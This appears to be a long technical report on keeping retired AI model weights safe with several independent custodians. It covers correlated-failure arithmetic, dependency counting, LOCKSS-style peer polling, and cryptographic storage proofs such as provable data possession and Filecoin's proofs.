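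The National Library of Scotland doesn't report the loss of any copies, so a test of only whether files survived would have missed most of the damage. Separate passwords for each copy might not have helped either, because readers depended on a shared way of reaching the material. (The attackers may have hit a different system from the one that Rosenthal and colleagues admired in 2005.) AI custodians could accidentally create the same dependence by using one website to receive deposits or one catalogue to find them. Each custodian should be able to identify its files, check them and hand them over with the others' computers switched off.

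### What independence is worth in years

Baker and colleagues also worked out how much correlated failure shortens the life of stored data. For several copies of the same material, their formula is:

MTTDL = α^(r−1) × MV^r / MRV^(r−1)

- MTTDL is the mean time to data loss, the average wait until no good copy is left.
- r is the number of copies.
- MV is the mean time to a visible fault in one copy, meaning a failure that somebody notices at once.
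- MRV is the mean time that it takes to repair the copy after such a failure.
- α is the correlation factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. At α = 1 the copies are independent. At α = 0.1, once one copy has failed, the average wait for the next failure is a tenth as long.

The derivation of the formula starts with a copy that fails on average once every MV years and takes MRV years to repair. The chance that a second copy fails during the repair is about MRV/MV if the two are independent, and MRV/(α × MV) if they aren't. All the data is lost only if the other r − 1 copies all fail during the repair. Raising that chance to the power r − 1 gives the proportion of first failures that end in total loss, and dividing MV by that proportion gives the formula.

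Suppose, for illustration, that a custodian loses its copy once every 10 years on average and needs 3 months to replace it. The mean time between losses (MV) is then 40 times the mean time to repair (MRV). Each extra independent copy multiplies the expected time until every copy is lost by 40, so three copies would be expected to last 10 × 40 × 40 = 16,000 years. If failures are correlated, with α = 0.1, each extra copy multiplies that time by only 4.

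| Copies | α | Mean time to loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16,000 years | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 160 years | 27% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2,560 years | 2% |

Adding two custodians to the three correlated ones helps a good deal, but making the original three independent would help more. At α = 0.1, seven correlated custodians would be needed to outlast three independent ones. At α = 0.025, a new custodian would add nothing, because the multiplier would fall from 40 to 1.

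This version of the formula assumes that people notice a failure immediately. They often don't, because a damaged file looks normal until someone opens it, and archives may leave files unopened for years. Baker and colleagues call such unnoticed damage a latent fault. They illustrate its effect on two hard-disk copies with a related formula that includes the time before anyone discovers the damage. They assume that a disk fails visibly once in about 160 years on average, and silently five times as often, once in 32 years.

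If nobody checks the disks, the expected time to loss is 32 years, the same as the expected wait for the first silent fault. The second copy adds almost no protection, because damage to the first stays unrepaired until the second fails too. With checks three times a year, a fault stays hidden for two months on average, and the expected time to loss rises to about 6,129 years. If α then falls from 1 (independent copies) to 0.1, the expected time drops to about 613 years. The chance of losing the data within 50 years is 79% without checks, 0.8% with checks and independent copies, and 7.8% with checks and α = 0.1.

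In this example, frequent checking therefore matters even more than independence, and it is far easier to arrange. A custodian can recompute the hashes of a 2 TB model overnight, but finding a new cloud supplier or source of income may take a year.

### How far to trust the formula

The 16,000-year figure rests on simplifying assumptions and should not be read as a forecast. The model assumes that failures are memoryless, so a custodian in a budget crisis is no more likely to fail this year than in any other. It applies one value of α to every later failure, treats all repairs as happening over the same period, and leaves out damage that no check can detect. It also counts first failures as though only one of the copies could fail first. In fact, any of the three custodians could, and allowing for this would cut the figure to about a third.

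The calculation is most reliable when repairs take much less time than the average wait for the next failure. In the institutional example with α = 0.1, the average wait for a second failure is one year and the repair takes three months, which is close enough to make the result less reliable. Baker and colleagues suggest a rough lower bound for α of ten times MRV/MV. Here that would be 0.25, and three custodians would then last 1,000 years instead of 160. Correlation still greatly shortens the expected survival time, but by how much depends heavily on α, which nobody knows.

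Representing shared causes by α has a more basic problem. In the formula, a first failure makes the next one come sooner, but each extra copy still lengthens the expected time to loss as long as α isn't too small. But if one cloud company holds all the copies and deletes them together once every 200 years on average, the expected time to loss can't exceed 200 years, however many copies there are. The counting test would identify that company immediately. It makes sense to look for such causes first and use the formula only for the looser connections that remain.

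Even for disks, α is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues took the value of 0.1 from earlier work on disk arrays and called it conservative, since they reckoned α could vary over at least five orders of magnitude. They conceded that many people regard modelling correlations as a "black art". They had some evidence that disks fail together. A researcher at Berkeley had logged every fault among 368 disks for six months, and one power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts.

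There is much less data on institutions. Five custodians that each fail once a decade would have about ten failures between them in twenty years. If they were fully independent, about one of those ten would be followed by another custodian's failure within the three months that repair takes. At α = 0.1, about six would be. Twenty years of records might distinguish the two cases, but by then the custodians would have replaced most of their staff, software and suppliers, so the result would no longer describe them.

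Institutions also tend to hide their failures. Both papers from 2005 say that archives cover up data losses, and Rosenthal and colleagues say they know of several incidents that they can't cite or discuss. Both papers recommend copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report mistakes without being punished. AI custodians could agree from the start to use a similar system, and to report near misses as well as losses. These reports wouldn't provide a reliable estimate of α for a long time, but they would show which causes to add to the counting test.

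### Five custodians, counted

The five custodians in this example are invented. They have agreed that any three can approve a release, and each holds a complete copy.

| Custodian | Where it keeps its copy | Who pays | Archive software |
|---|---|---|---|
| University library, United States | Cloud company X, in Virginia | The university, plus a small grant from the developer | P |
| Non-profit archive, United States | Cloud company X, in Virginia | The developer, for 60% of its budget | Q |
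| Research library, United Kingdom | Cloud company X, in London | Its own endowment | P |
| National archive, Germany | Its own machines | The German government | P |
| Storage company, Canada | Its own machines | The developer, through annual fees | Its own |

On paper this is a varied group, with four countries and five kinds of institution. The counts are less reassuring. Company X is American.

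| Single cause | Custodians it could disable | Custodians it could direct |
|---|---|---|
| Company X closes its customers' accounts | 3 | 0 |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in program P | 3 | 3, if they sign on the same machines |
| The US government issues an order | 3, one of them through company X | 2 |
| The developer stops paying, or threatens to | 2 | Perhaps 2 |
| Fire destroys X's data centre in Virginia | 2 | 0 |

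Three of these causes could each block a release. The flaw in program P is the worst, because an attacker might forge three approvals and obtain the model. It would be worse still if company X failed while the national archive was recovering from an attack on program P, because the only copy left would be with the Canadian storage company, which gets part of its income from the developer's fees.

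Changing one custodian's setup is enough to prevent any single cause from blocking or forcing a release. If the British research library moves its copy to its own machines and replaces program P with program Q, company X can disable only two custodians, and so can a flaw in either program. The American government's order can no longer affect the London copy through X, so it too can disable only two. The group still fails the strict standard, because every cause in the table can disable two custodians.

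The developer's influence would need a different remedy. The developer could pay the non-profit archive and the storage company in advance, or the group could replace one of them. The custodians should also keep their signing keys off the machines that run the archive software, which costs little and stops someone who breaks into those machines from signing in a custodian's name.

### An owner can change before the files do

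Hugging Face runs the main public platform for sharing open-weight models, and an archive looking for a technically capable partner might well consider it. It isn't a custodian in the sense used here, because it has accepted no duty to hold a secret model for others, and anyone can keep their own copies of the open models it hosts. Its recent history shows how quickly the answers to the counting test can change.

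In 2025 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) also quotes his view that concentrated power is the biggest risk in AI. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Until then Hugging Face's backers had included three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

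Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies aimed to close it in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may not lead to any action.

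In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promises to keep the platform open and support models from every developer, and says that users won't need Nvidia's hardware. He may well mean it, and Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep developers on the platform. But the counting test concerns what an owner could do, and an owner that makes such a promise can still change its policy.

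That became a practical question within weeks. Huang resigned on 12 November, and in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Pragya described worries that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to reinstate him, but it did so six days later, after what the company described as input from people at "senior levels of the United States government", according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). A custodian whose future owner seemed stable could therefore have seen that owner's leadership change twice between two annual reviews, though none of this shows that anyone interfered with Hugging Face.

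Custodians may also depend on Nvidia in several ways. NDTV notes that the company has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. A university custodian might therefore test a model from an Nvidia-backed developer on Nvidia chips, using a computer that relies on software from an Nvidia subsidiary.

These connections aren't equally dangerous. A chip supplier can't easily disable machines that a university already owns, so the university could have years to find another supplier. The owner of open-source software also has limited power, because users can keep their current version and other people can maintain it, although a faulty update could still do harm. An owner with access to the servers could act the same day. When counting, it helps to record how quickly each cause could take effect and whether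 the custodian would have time to respond.

### Checking again

A custodian's independence when it signs is a poor guide to its independence ten years later. No custody scheme offers a tested timetable for rechecking it, but the cases suggest some sensible rules.

Each custodian could sign a yearly declaration naming its owners, large funders, cloud and software suppliers, contractors, and everyone who can delete the copy or use the keys. Suppliers would have to name their own main suppliers. Someone would then have to compare the declarations, because no custodian can tell from its own answers that two others have hired the same contractor. If publishing the declarations would help thieves, the custodians could show them to an auditor and publish only the counts.

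Custodians should report some changes before the annual declaration. A custodian that agrees to be sold should tell the others when it signs the agreement, not when the sale completes. In Hugging Face's case, that would give at least four months' notice, and probably more. A custodian should also report a new cloud supplier, a large grant from the developer, or a government order that it is free to disclose.

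The declaration should also cover confidential commitments. In December 2026 Huang confirmed that Nvidia had accepted a non-public agreement with China, as a condition of buying the network-equipment maker Mellanox, not to transfer critical technology to the United States. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that nobody has publicly identified the technologies. An outsider could not have learned of this restriction from the company's ownership records. A custodian might be unable to reveal the terms of such an agreement, but it could often say whether one existed, and the other custodians could then decide whether to rely on that custodian.

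Custodians can declare only the dependencies they know about, so they should also run drills. An auditor might tell every custodian one morning to assume that company X has disappeared, and to produce its copy and the correct hash by evening without using X's services. Any custodian that fails has found a dependency. The next year's drill could assume the loss of program P or the contractor instead.

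Custodians should make big changes at different times. Rosenthal and colleagues noted that the British Library planned to replace its equipment in stages, so that different copies would run different versions of the software. If all five custodians install the same update on the same weekend, a fault in it can reach every copy before anyone notices, and people make more mistakes when they are already dealing with an emergency. A gap of a few weeks between updates would leave some copies untouched while the first custodian checked for problems.

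When a custodian becomes too closely tied to another, the group needs to replace it without losing its copy. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to another laboratory, where few people knew about the tapes. When researchers later wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much data to index again. A departing custodian should therefore keep its copy until its successor has checked the hashes, run the model and signed for it.

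## How can custodians check one another's copies?

A custodian that takes over a model needs to check it against a hash that no one has changed. Suppose a university library keeps a model and its hash on the same server. An intruder alters some of the weights, runs SHA-256 on the altered file, and replaces the stored hash with the new one. Every night the library's software hashes the file, finds that the result matches the stored hash, and reports no problem.

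Rosenthal and colleagues note that a stored hash is also data that somebody has to preserve. If it disagrees with the file, either could be damaged. If the hashes move to a second archive, somebody has to check that archive too. The researchers dismissed printing the hashes on acid-free paper, because a large archive has at least one for every item and staff couldn't look them all up and retype them. Paper would be more practical for AI custodians, because a single hash of the manifest, the signed list of deposited files and their hashes, covers every file on the list. A group with fifty models could print the fifty manifest hashes on one sheet and keep a copy in each custodian's safe.

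The developer's signature on the manifest makes forgery harder, as long as the developer's private key stays secret and the custodian has the genuine public key. Neither is certain over several decades. Hash algorithms can also become insecure. By 2005 researchers had apparently broken MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used algorithms, and an attacker may know about such a break long before the public does. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) concludes that an archive with stored hashes or signatures still needs a way to compare its copies with other archives' copies, in case those safeguards fail.

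### How a library polls its peers

In a mutual audit, custodians compare newly computed fingerprints of their copies and repair those that don't match. LOCKSS, the Stanford system in which each library runs its own machine, has worked this way since its first tests in 1999. Each library collects journals from the publisher's website. Publishers at the time didn't sign their articles or list the files in an issue, so the libraries had little to check their copies against except one another's.

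A library calls a separate poll on each archival unit, which is usually a year's run of one journal. In the version that Giuli and colleagues describe, the poll has four steps:

1. The library picks other libraries at random from a list of those that hold the same journal. It typically needs 10 votes and invites about 20 libraries.
2. It sends each voter a fresh random number.
3. The voter puts the number in front of its own copy, hashes the two together block by block, and returns the hashes. It can't reuse an old answer, because a new number changes every hash.
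4. The library does the same calculation on its own copy and counts how many voters agree with it.

The voters send only hashes, so a poll doesn't give the journal to anyone who lacks it. A weakness in the hash algorithm matters less in a poll than with a stored hash, because an attacker can't predict the next random number.

*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) counts a poll as a landslide if no more than three votes are in the minority. If at least seven of ten votes agree with a library's copy, the library keeps it and waits for the next poll. If three or fewer agree, the library assumes its copy is damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed, checks that the replacement matches that voter's vote, and counts the votes again.

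If four, five or six voters agree, the library changes nothing and raises an alarm. Random damage usually affects one copy at a time, so the library with the damaged copy disagrees with almost all the others, and the others are almost unanimous. A close vote suggests that many copies changed at once, most likely because of an attack. Staff then have to contact the other libraries, examine the differences and find out what happened.

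In LOCKSS, a library sends a repair only to one that has already agreed with it in a poll on the same material. The earlier vote proves that the other library once had the content, so nobody can use the repair system to get a first copy. Publishers care about this because they allow each library to keep a copy only for its own readers. *Gossip protocols* (DSHR's Blog, 2014) rejects a comparison of LOCKSS with networks whose members pass on whatever they receive to others at random. Sharing content that way would be a serious mistake for custodians of copyright material, and custodians of a secret model would have even more reason to avoid it.

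The polls are deliberately slow. Each library calls one about every three months, regardless of what the others do. An attacker can damage a good copy only when its owner calls a poll, so having more computers doesn't give the attacker more opportunities, and staff have months to respond to an alarm. The 2003 design also stops strangers from flooding the libraries with invitations by requiring extra computing for each one. A library whose archival unit takes two minutes to hash must do more than 13 minutes of otherwise useless computing for each voter it invites. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* gives a more general reason for going slowly: a system that repairs damage quickly and automatically will also fail quickly.

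### Simulated attacks

Maniatis and colleagues tested their design in a simulation of 1,000 libraries that each held the same archival unit. The attacker first took over 1% to 40% of the libraries and had unlimited computing power. Its machines voted honestly for up to 20 years while recommending one another as voters. They then attacked for up to 10 years, voting for a false version only in polls they were sure to win by a landslide. The researchers called the damage irrecoverable once the attacker's machines and the altered copies made up more than half the network.

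Libraries were best protected when each kept adding a few institutions its staff knew to its list of possible voters. When libraries refreshed 10% of the list this way at each poll, an attacker that started with up to 34% of the network never caused irrecoverable damage, and one that started with more did so in at most 12% of runs. Libraries that refreshed their lists less did worse. When they refreshed little and the attacker started with 40% of the network, the chance of catching it in time was 37%.

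An attacker that started with control of 34% of the libraries raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by 2.7 percentage points, on top of the risk from the libraries it already controlled. The result therefore shows only that the polls limited further damage. An attacker that started with 8% spent more than 16 years gaining influence and another year attacking, and altered only an extra 0.8% of the copies.

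False alarms were rare when the researchers ran the simulation without an attacker and assumed that each library suffered unnoticed damage every five years. In the worst case, a false alarm occurred somewhere in the network every 44 days, but a typical library had one about every 120 years.

The system was vulnerable to attacks that wasted the libraries' time. In the 2003 simulation, about 60 machines sending pointless invitations could stop all 1,000 libraries from completing their polls, although the libraries would notice after about nine months. Giuli and colleagues responded by having each library collect votes one at a time over several months, instead of needing all its voters at once. Libraries also limited the invitations they would consider from strangers and from libraries that owed them votes.

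In a 2004 draft of their paper, Giuli and colleagues simulated 100 libraries for two years under the new rules. These are the results for libraries with 600 archival units of half a gigabyte each:

| Attack | Average share of copies damaged | Effect on polls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052% | None |
| The attacker repeatedly cuts off every library for six months, with 30-day breaks | 0.29% | Successful polls become much rarer |
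| The attacker sends worthless invitations to every library for two years | 0.059% | Each poll costs up to 33% more |
| An attacker with unlimited computing power follows the rules and asks for as many votes as it can get | 0.062% | Each poll costs 2.5 times as much, and the gap between polls grows by 10% |

An attacker had to cut off communication for at least 60 days at a time to make successful polls a tenth as frequent. Even six months without communication did limited harm, because copies don't decay much faster when nobody is checking them.

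These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's designers, who acknowledged in 2003 that they hadn't shown that their simulated attacks were the best possible. The designers also assumed that libraries would use several independently written versions of the software, which Rosenthal and colleagues had not seen in any working archive as of 2005. If every library ran the same program, a single flaw could give an attacker control of far more than the 40% of libraries that the simulations allowed for.

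### What has changed since

The closest working example for a small group of custodians is CLOCKSS, a non-profit archive that libraries and publishers run jointly on LOCKSS software. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* lists twelve machines, five in the United States and seven in other countries and territories, each with a complete copy of the archive. Because the twelve machines are a known group and check each other's digital certificates, CLOCKSS dropped defences against strangers who invent new identities.

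In a document from about 2014, CLOCKSS also describes how its polls work file by file. Each voter adds a random number to the caller's number before hashing. Each machine polls the others on a given archival unit about every 100 days, so one of the twelve copies is checked roughly every 8 days. Over 59 days of monitoring, the machines completed more than 40,000 polls, and the overwhelming majority ended in complete agreement. The exceptions probably involved machines that were still collecting the material.

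Since then the LOCKSS team has rewritten the software. Version 2 splits the old single program into separate containers and stores content in a new way, but the team says the audit and repair protocol is the same, so machines with the old and new versions can share a network. The old version required a particular family of Linux, while the new one runs on many kinds, which slightly reduces the danger of one flaw affecting everybody.

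### Five voters instead of a thousand

No one appears to have used these methods on AI models, so what follows is an inference from the library system. The example is a 2 TB model held by five to nine custodians.

Polls take little computing. At 1 GB per second, a custodian reads 2 TB in about 33 minutes, and a modern processor can do the hashing at the same time. Suppose that every custodian calls a poll once every 100 days and votes in all the others' polls. In a group of five, each would read its copy five times in that period, taking 2 hours 47 minutes in total. In a group of nine, each would need five hours. There is no reason to make polls require extra computing to deter abuse, because the others would soon telephone a custodian that kept sending pointless invitations.

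Five reads every 100 days come to about 18 a year, and custodians that use slow archive storage may pay a retrieval fee for each. They could instead hold joint polls, in which everyone contributes a random number, combines the numbers into one, and hashes the model once. This would cut the total to about four reads a year.

The protection that LOCKSS gets from having many voters is harder to replace. Suppose an attacker controls a third of a large network and a library draws 20 voters at random. The attacker needs 17 of them to make the library discard a good copy, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. If only ten libraries vote, the attacker needs seven, and the probability rises to about 2%. In a group of five, everybody votes, so the result doesn't depend on a random draw. The attacker wins every poll if it controls enough custodians and loses every poll otherwise. All the protection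 then has to come from the custodians' independence, which the counting test measures.

The landslide rule also stops working when a custodian has only four others to ask. With a minority limit of three, a copy counts as both good and damaged if two custodians agree with it and two disagree. A percentage causes problems too, because an 80% landslide among four voters requires all four. If one copy is damaged and its custodian polls first, it finds that all four others disagree and replaces the copy automatically. But if a custodian with a good copy polls first, it gets only three votes out of four and raises an alarm about the same damage.

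A small group would do better to treat any disagreement as an alarm than to repair copies automatically. If each copy suffers damage every five years, a network of 1,000 libraries has 200 damaged copies a year, too many to handle this way, but five custodians have only one. The real rate seems to be much lower. Maniatis and colleagues reported one undetected error that affected polls in more than 200 machine-years of testing. At that rate, five custodians would see an error about every 40 years, and nine about every 22 years. Even if errors were ten times as common on larger disks, people could investigate each one.

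Absent voters are a bigger risk in a small group. Suppose an attacker controls two of five custodians and knocks two more offline. The fifth calls a poll and receives two votes, both against its good copy. If the custodians count only the votes they receive, the good copy loses unanimously. They should instead require agreement from a majority of the whole group, such as three of five. The attacker then has only two of the three votes it needs, so the fifth custodian keeps its copy and waits.

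LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four copies, because three are needed for a majority and one may be unavailable at any time. Five custodians can tolerate two of them being absent or wrong, and nine can tolerate four.

Small groups also need protection against copying and lying. If all the voters hash the same random number with identical files, their answers will be identical, and a custodian that has lost its copy could repeat someone else's answer. Each voter should therefore include its own name in what it hashes. It should also sign its answer and send it to the whole group. In LOCKSS a voter doesn't need to learn the result of the poll, but among five custodians, the one that called the poll could be lying about the count. Any custodian with a good copy can check the signed votes by repeating the calculation. Storage networks use other kinds of proof that can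 be checked without a copy.

The custodians can compare hashes only if they have exactly the same encrypted file. If each encrypted the model with its own key, the files would all differ even though the weights inside were the same.

### Check often and repair slowly

A LOCKSS poll both checks a copy and repairs it, so slowing down the polls slows down both. Five custodians can separate checks from repairs. Checking every week does no harm if reading the files takes few resources, but repairs could spread a false version, so people should approve them first.

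Rosenthal and colleagues think that a system with both stored hashes and mutual audit would resist damage better than one with either alone. Custodians of AI models can easily have both, since the developer supplies a manifest at deposit. For each custodian, comparing the results of the two checks narrows down the cause:

| Matches its stored manifest? | Agrees with the majority? | Likely explanation | What to do |
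|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing has changed since deposit | Nothing |
| No | No | This copy is damaged | Replace the damaged parts |
| No | Yes | The stored manifest has changed, or someone has altered most of the copies | Repair nothing and get out the printed manifests |
| Yes | No | Most of the other copies have changed, or someone has altered both this copy and its manifest | Repair nothing and get out the printed manifests |

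The last row covers the intruder at the university library. The library's own check still passes, but its vote no longer matches the other custodians' copies. The printed manifests then show which version was deposited, unless someone has also tampered with the manifests in several safes.

The manifest should divide the model into pieces so that custodians can find and repair damage without moving the entire file. A 2 TB model divided into 1 GB pieces has 2,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, so a complete vote is only 64 kilobytes. A custodian with one bad piece would request another copy of it, check that copy against the manifest, and keep the damaged version until the group had found the cause.

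The LOCKSS rule about earlier votes is useful for small repairs but too permissive when a custodian requests the whole model. Suppose a fire destroys one copy, and an intruder then uses that custodian's credentials to request another. The custodian has an excellent voting record, so under the LOCKSS rule the others would send the intruder the complete model. Before sending more than a few pieces, a majority of the custodians should confirm the request with people they know, preferably in person. They would need a similar procedure for a new custodian, because it has no voting record and could never receive a copy under the rule.

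A small group of custodians can discard much of LOCKSS, and might find it simpler to hire one auditor to check all the copies. In *2 P2P or Not 2 P2P?*, Roussopoulos, Giuli and colleagues treat a limited budget as the main reason to choose a peer-to-peer network, and say that people with ample money are usually better off with central control. Storage and hashing for AI custody would cost little, and a frontier developer could easily pay for an auditor. But the paper also argues that digital archives need mutual distrust to stop one failure from spreading to every copy. An auditor with the power to order repairs could spread a false version to all five custodians in an afternoon. An auditor that could only read the votes and report disagreements would be much safer, and could work alongside the polls.

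Custodians could also avoid depending on a single program more easily than libraries can. LOCKSS has to collect websites and show pages to readers, while a poll on a frozen model involves little more than reading a file, hashing it and signing the result. A competent programmer could write this in a few days. Two or three custodians could each commission their own version and test the versions against one another, so a flaw in one wouldn't give an attacker a majority.

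### Matching copies of the wrong file

Custodians can compare their copies to confirm that they match, but not that the developer deposited the right model. LOCKSS libraries each collect their own copy from the publisher's public website, so agreement among them is good evidence of what the publisher was showing its readers. A closed model has no public version to collect, so custodians have only the developer's word for what the files are.

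Custodians can use part of the library method by each receiving the files directly from the developer, instead of having the first custodian pass them on. If the hashes of their copies match, the developer sent everyone the same files and nobody altered them on the way. But if the developer sent all five custodians an earlier, weaker model, the hashes would still match decades later. To discover the substitution, someone would have to test what the model does.

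## What can a storage network prove about a copy it holds?

Custodians that each hold a whole copy of a model can check one another by comparing hashes. Storage proofs are meant for people who have no copy to compare, such as regulators and journalists. A storage proof is a cryptographic answer to a random challenge, and it shows that whoever answered still has the file. The person checking needs only a small key or fingerprint. Public storage networks run such proofs every day on ordinary files, but no developer of a leading closed model appears to publish them for its retired models.

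### Checking a file without having it

In the simplest method, the owner hashes the file separately with each of several secret random keys before handing it over, and records the results. To check the archive later, the owner reveals one key and asks for the matching hash. Each key works only once, and the archive has to read the whole file for every check, which takes about half an hour for a 2 TB model.

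In 2007 two groups published methods that read only a small part of the file. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed one, and Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, proposed the other, which they called a proof of retrievability. Provable data possession has four steps:

1. Preparation. The owner divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each. The archive receives the blocks and the tags. The owner keeps the key and may delete the file.
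2. Challenge. The owner sends random values that select some of the blocks and give each a random multiplier.
3. Answer. The archive multiplies each selected block by its multiplier, adds up the results, combines the tags to match, and returns two short values.
4. Check. The owner uses the secret key to test whether the two values fit together.

The mathematics treats each block as one very large number, b. Its tag is

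T = (h(W) × g^b)^d mod N

- N is the product of two large primes that only the owner knows.
- g is a public number.
- W is a secret label for the block's position, and h turns it into a number.
- d is a secret exponent.

When the archive multiplies tags together, the blocks in the exponents add up, so one value can stand for hundreds of blocks. The owner can cancel d and divide out the labels, which leaves g raised to the weighted sum of the blocks. For each challenge the owner also picks a new secret number s and sends the archive g^s. The archive must raise g^s to the same weighted sum and return a hash of the result. It can't do this from the tags alone, so it needs the blocks. The multipliers used in the weighted sum prevent the archive from keeping a few sums computed in advance and deleting the blocks.

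*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a 4 GB file with a million blocks. The tags take up 128 MB, and the owner keeps about 3 KB. The challenge is 168 bytes long and the answer is 148 bytes. At the same ratio, the tags for a 2 TB model would take up 64 GB.

### How many blocks to ask for

If a fraction p of the blocks is missing and the owner asks for c randomly chosen blocks, the chance that at least one of them is missing is about 1 − (1 − p)^c.

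| Blocks checked | Chance of noticing if 1% is missing | Chance of noticing if 0.1% is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 460 | 99% | 37% |
| 4,600 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The size of the file barely affects how much data an archive must read for a check. A 2 TB model has about 500 million blocks of 4 KB, and reading 460 of them, less than 2 MB, gives a 99% chance of exposing a 1% loss. The archive mustn't know in advance which blocks the owner will choose, or it could keep those and discard the rest.

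Spot checks are very unlikely to detect very small losses. If one block of the 500 million is missing, a challenge for 460 blocks has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. With daily challenges, finding it would take about 3,000 years on average. If the missing block held two thousand of a model's trillion weights, the model might well still run normally, but it would not if the block held part of the tokenizer. Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit can make an encrypted file unreadable.

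### Repairing what the checks miss

Error-correcting codes add redundant blocks that let the owner rebuild a small number of damaged ones. Spot checks then only need to catch damage too extensive to repair.

Juels and Kaliski give the example of a 2 GB file in blocks of 16 bytes. The owner takes the blocks in groups of 223 and adds 32 redundant blocks to each, so that a group can lose any 16 of its 255 blocks without harm. The owner then encrypts the blocks, adds a million random check blocks called sentinels, and shuffles everything. The archive can't tell which blocks are sentinels or which belong to the same group. If it knew the groups, it could ruin the file by deleting 17 blocks from one of them, with almost no risk of discovery.

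In each challenge, the owner asks for the contents of 1,000 sentinels. Suppose the archive has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks. That is about 1.3 blocks per group on average, and the chance that any of the roughly 600,000 groups is too damaged to repair is below 1 in 200,000. The owner has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting the corruption in each challenge, and the chance of missing it in all of twelve challenges is less than one in a million. The 71.3% figure is cautious because it allows for an archive that still answers correctly about damaged blocks some of the time. If the archive always answered incorrectly about damaged blocks, a single challenge would detect the corruption 99.3% of the time.

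All this makes the file about 15% bigger, which would add 0.3 TB to a 2 TB model. Each sentinel works only once, so the owner gets 1,000 challenges, enough for nearly three years of daily checks or 83 years of monthly ones. Juels and Kaliski also describe a version that attaches short authentication codes to the blocks, which doesn't limit the number of challenges and makes the file 16.5% bigger.

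Shuffling would be a problem for a custodian that wants to run the model, because reading scattered blocks from a hard disk is more than ten times slower than reading them in order. Ateniese and colleagues therefore leave the original file in order and shuffle and encrypt only the redundant blocks. In their simulations, this gave an attacker very little extra advantage.

Neither method guarantees that the owner will get the file back. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that an archive can pass every test and still refuse to release the file. They see no way to prevent this, because an archive that recognises a real retrieval can always stop answering. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, by Shacham and Waters, later gave the first schemes with full security proofs against arbitrary adversaries, but those proofs still cover only what someone could extract from an archive that keeps answering.

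### What Filecoin adds

Suppose five companies each agree to store a copy of a model, but four of them keep nothing and pass every challenge on to the fifth. All five answer correctly, although only one copy exists. Curtmola, Khan and colleagues described this kind of collusion and designed a proof in which the owner stores several distinguishable replicas and checks that the servers can produce each one.

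Filecoin, a public storage network that began operating in 2020, applies a similar idea on a large scale. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer storage and earn the network's cryptocurrency, FIL. A storage provider packs data into sectors of 32 or 64 GiB, then seals each one by running a slow computation that encodes the data in a form unique to that provider and that moment. Filecoin's *Storage Miner* calls the evidence of correct sealing a proof of replication. A 2 TB model would fill 59 of the smaller sectors, and five sealed copies would look like five different sets of data.

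The provider then has to show that it keeps the sealed data. Filecoin's *Proof-of-Spacetime (PoSt)* describes a daily audit that challenges every sector ten times. The challenges depend on random numbers from a public source, which nobody can know far in advance. The provider must publish its proof on the network's blockchain within a half-hour window, and the record remains there for anyone to check. If a provider has lost 1% of a sector and can't recreate it in time, the audit has a 10% chance of exposing the loss in a day and a 95% chance in a month.

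A provider could in principle delete the sealed copy, keep the original data and seal it again for each audit. Filecoin's daily audits rely on this costing more than keeping the sealed copy. The assurance is therefore partly economic, and it depends on sealing staying slow and expensive. It also depends on the proof having no flaws. *Add a ProofExpiration*, a policy proposal for the network, would give each proof an expiry date in case a flaw is discovered. Providers that had sealed data with faulty code would have to replace it by that date or pay a fee.

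For data that customers read often, some Filecoin providers use a newer possession proof instead of proof of replication. A custodian that wants evidence of separate copies should check which proof its provider supplies.

### One operator posing as many

Filecoin's proofs concern physical copies and don't show who owns the machines. Filecoin explicitly counts two sealed copies of the same data by the same provider as two replicas. One company can also register as several providers, which is called a Sybil attack in computer security. Five sealed copies under five names could therefore pass every audit while sitting in one warehouse, where a single fire could destroy them all.

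According to Filecoin's *Sector*, the protocol also can't distinguish deals a provider makes with real clients from deals it makes with itself. Providers had a reason to fake deals, because stored data could earn them larger rewards than empty space. Filecoin responded by having people review clients and paying providers more to store data for those who passed.

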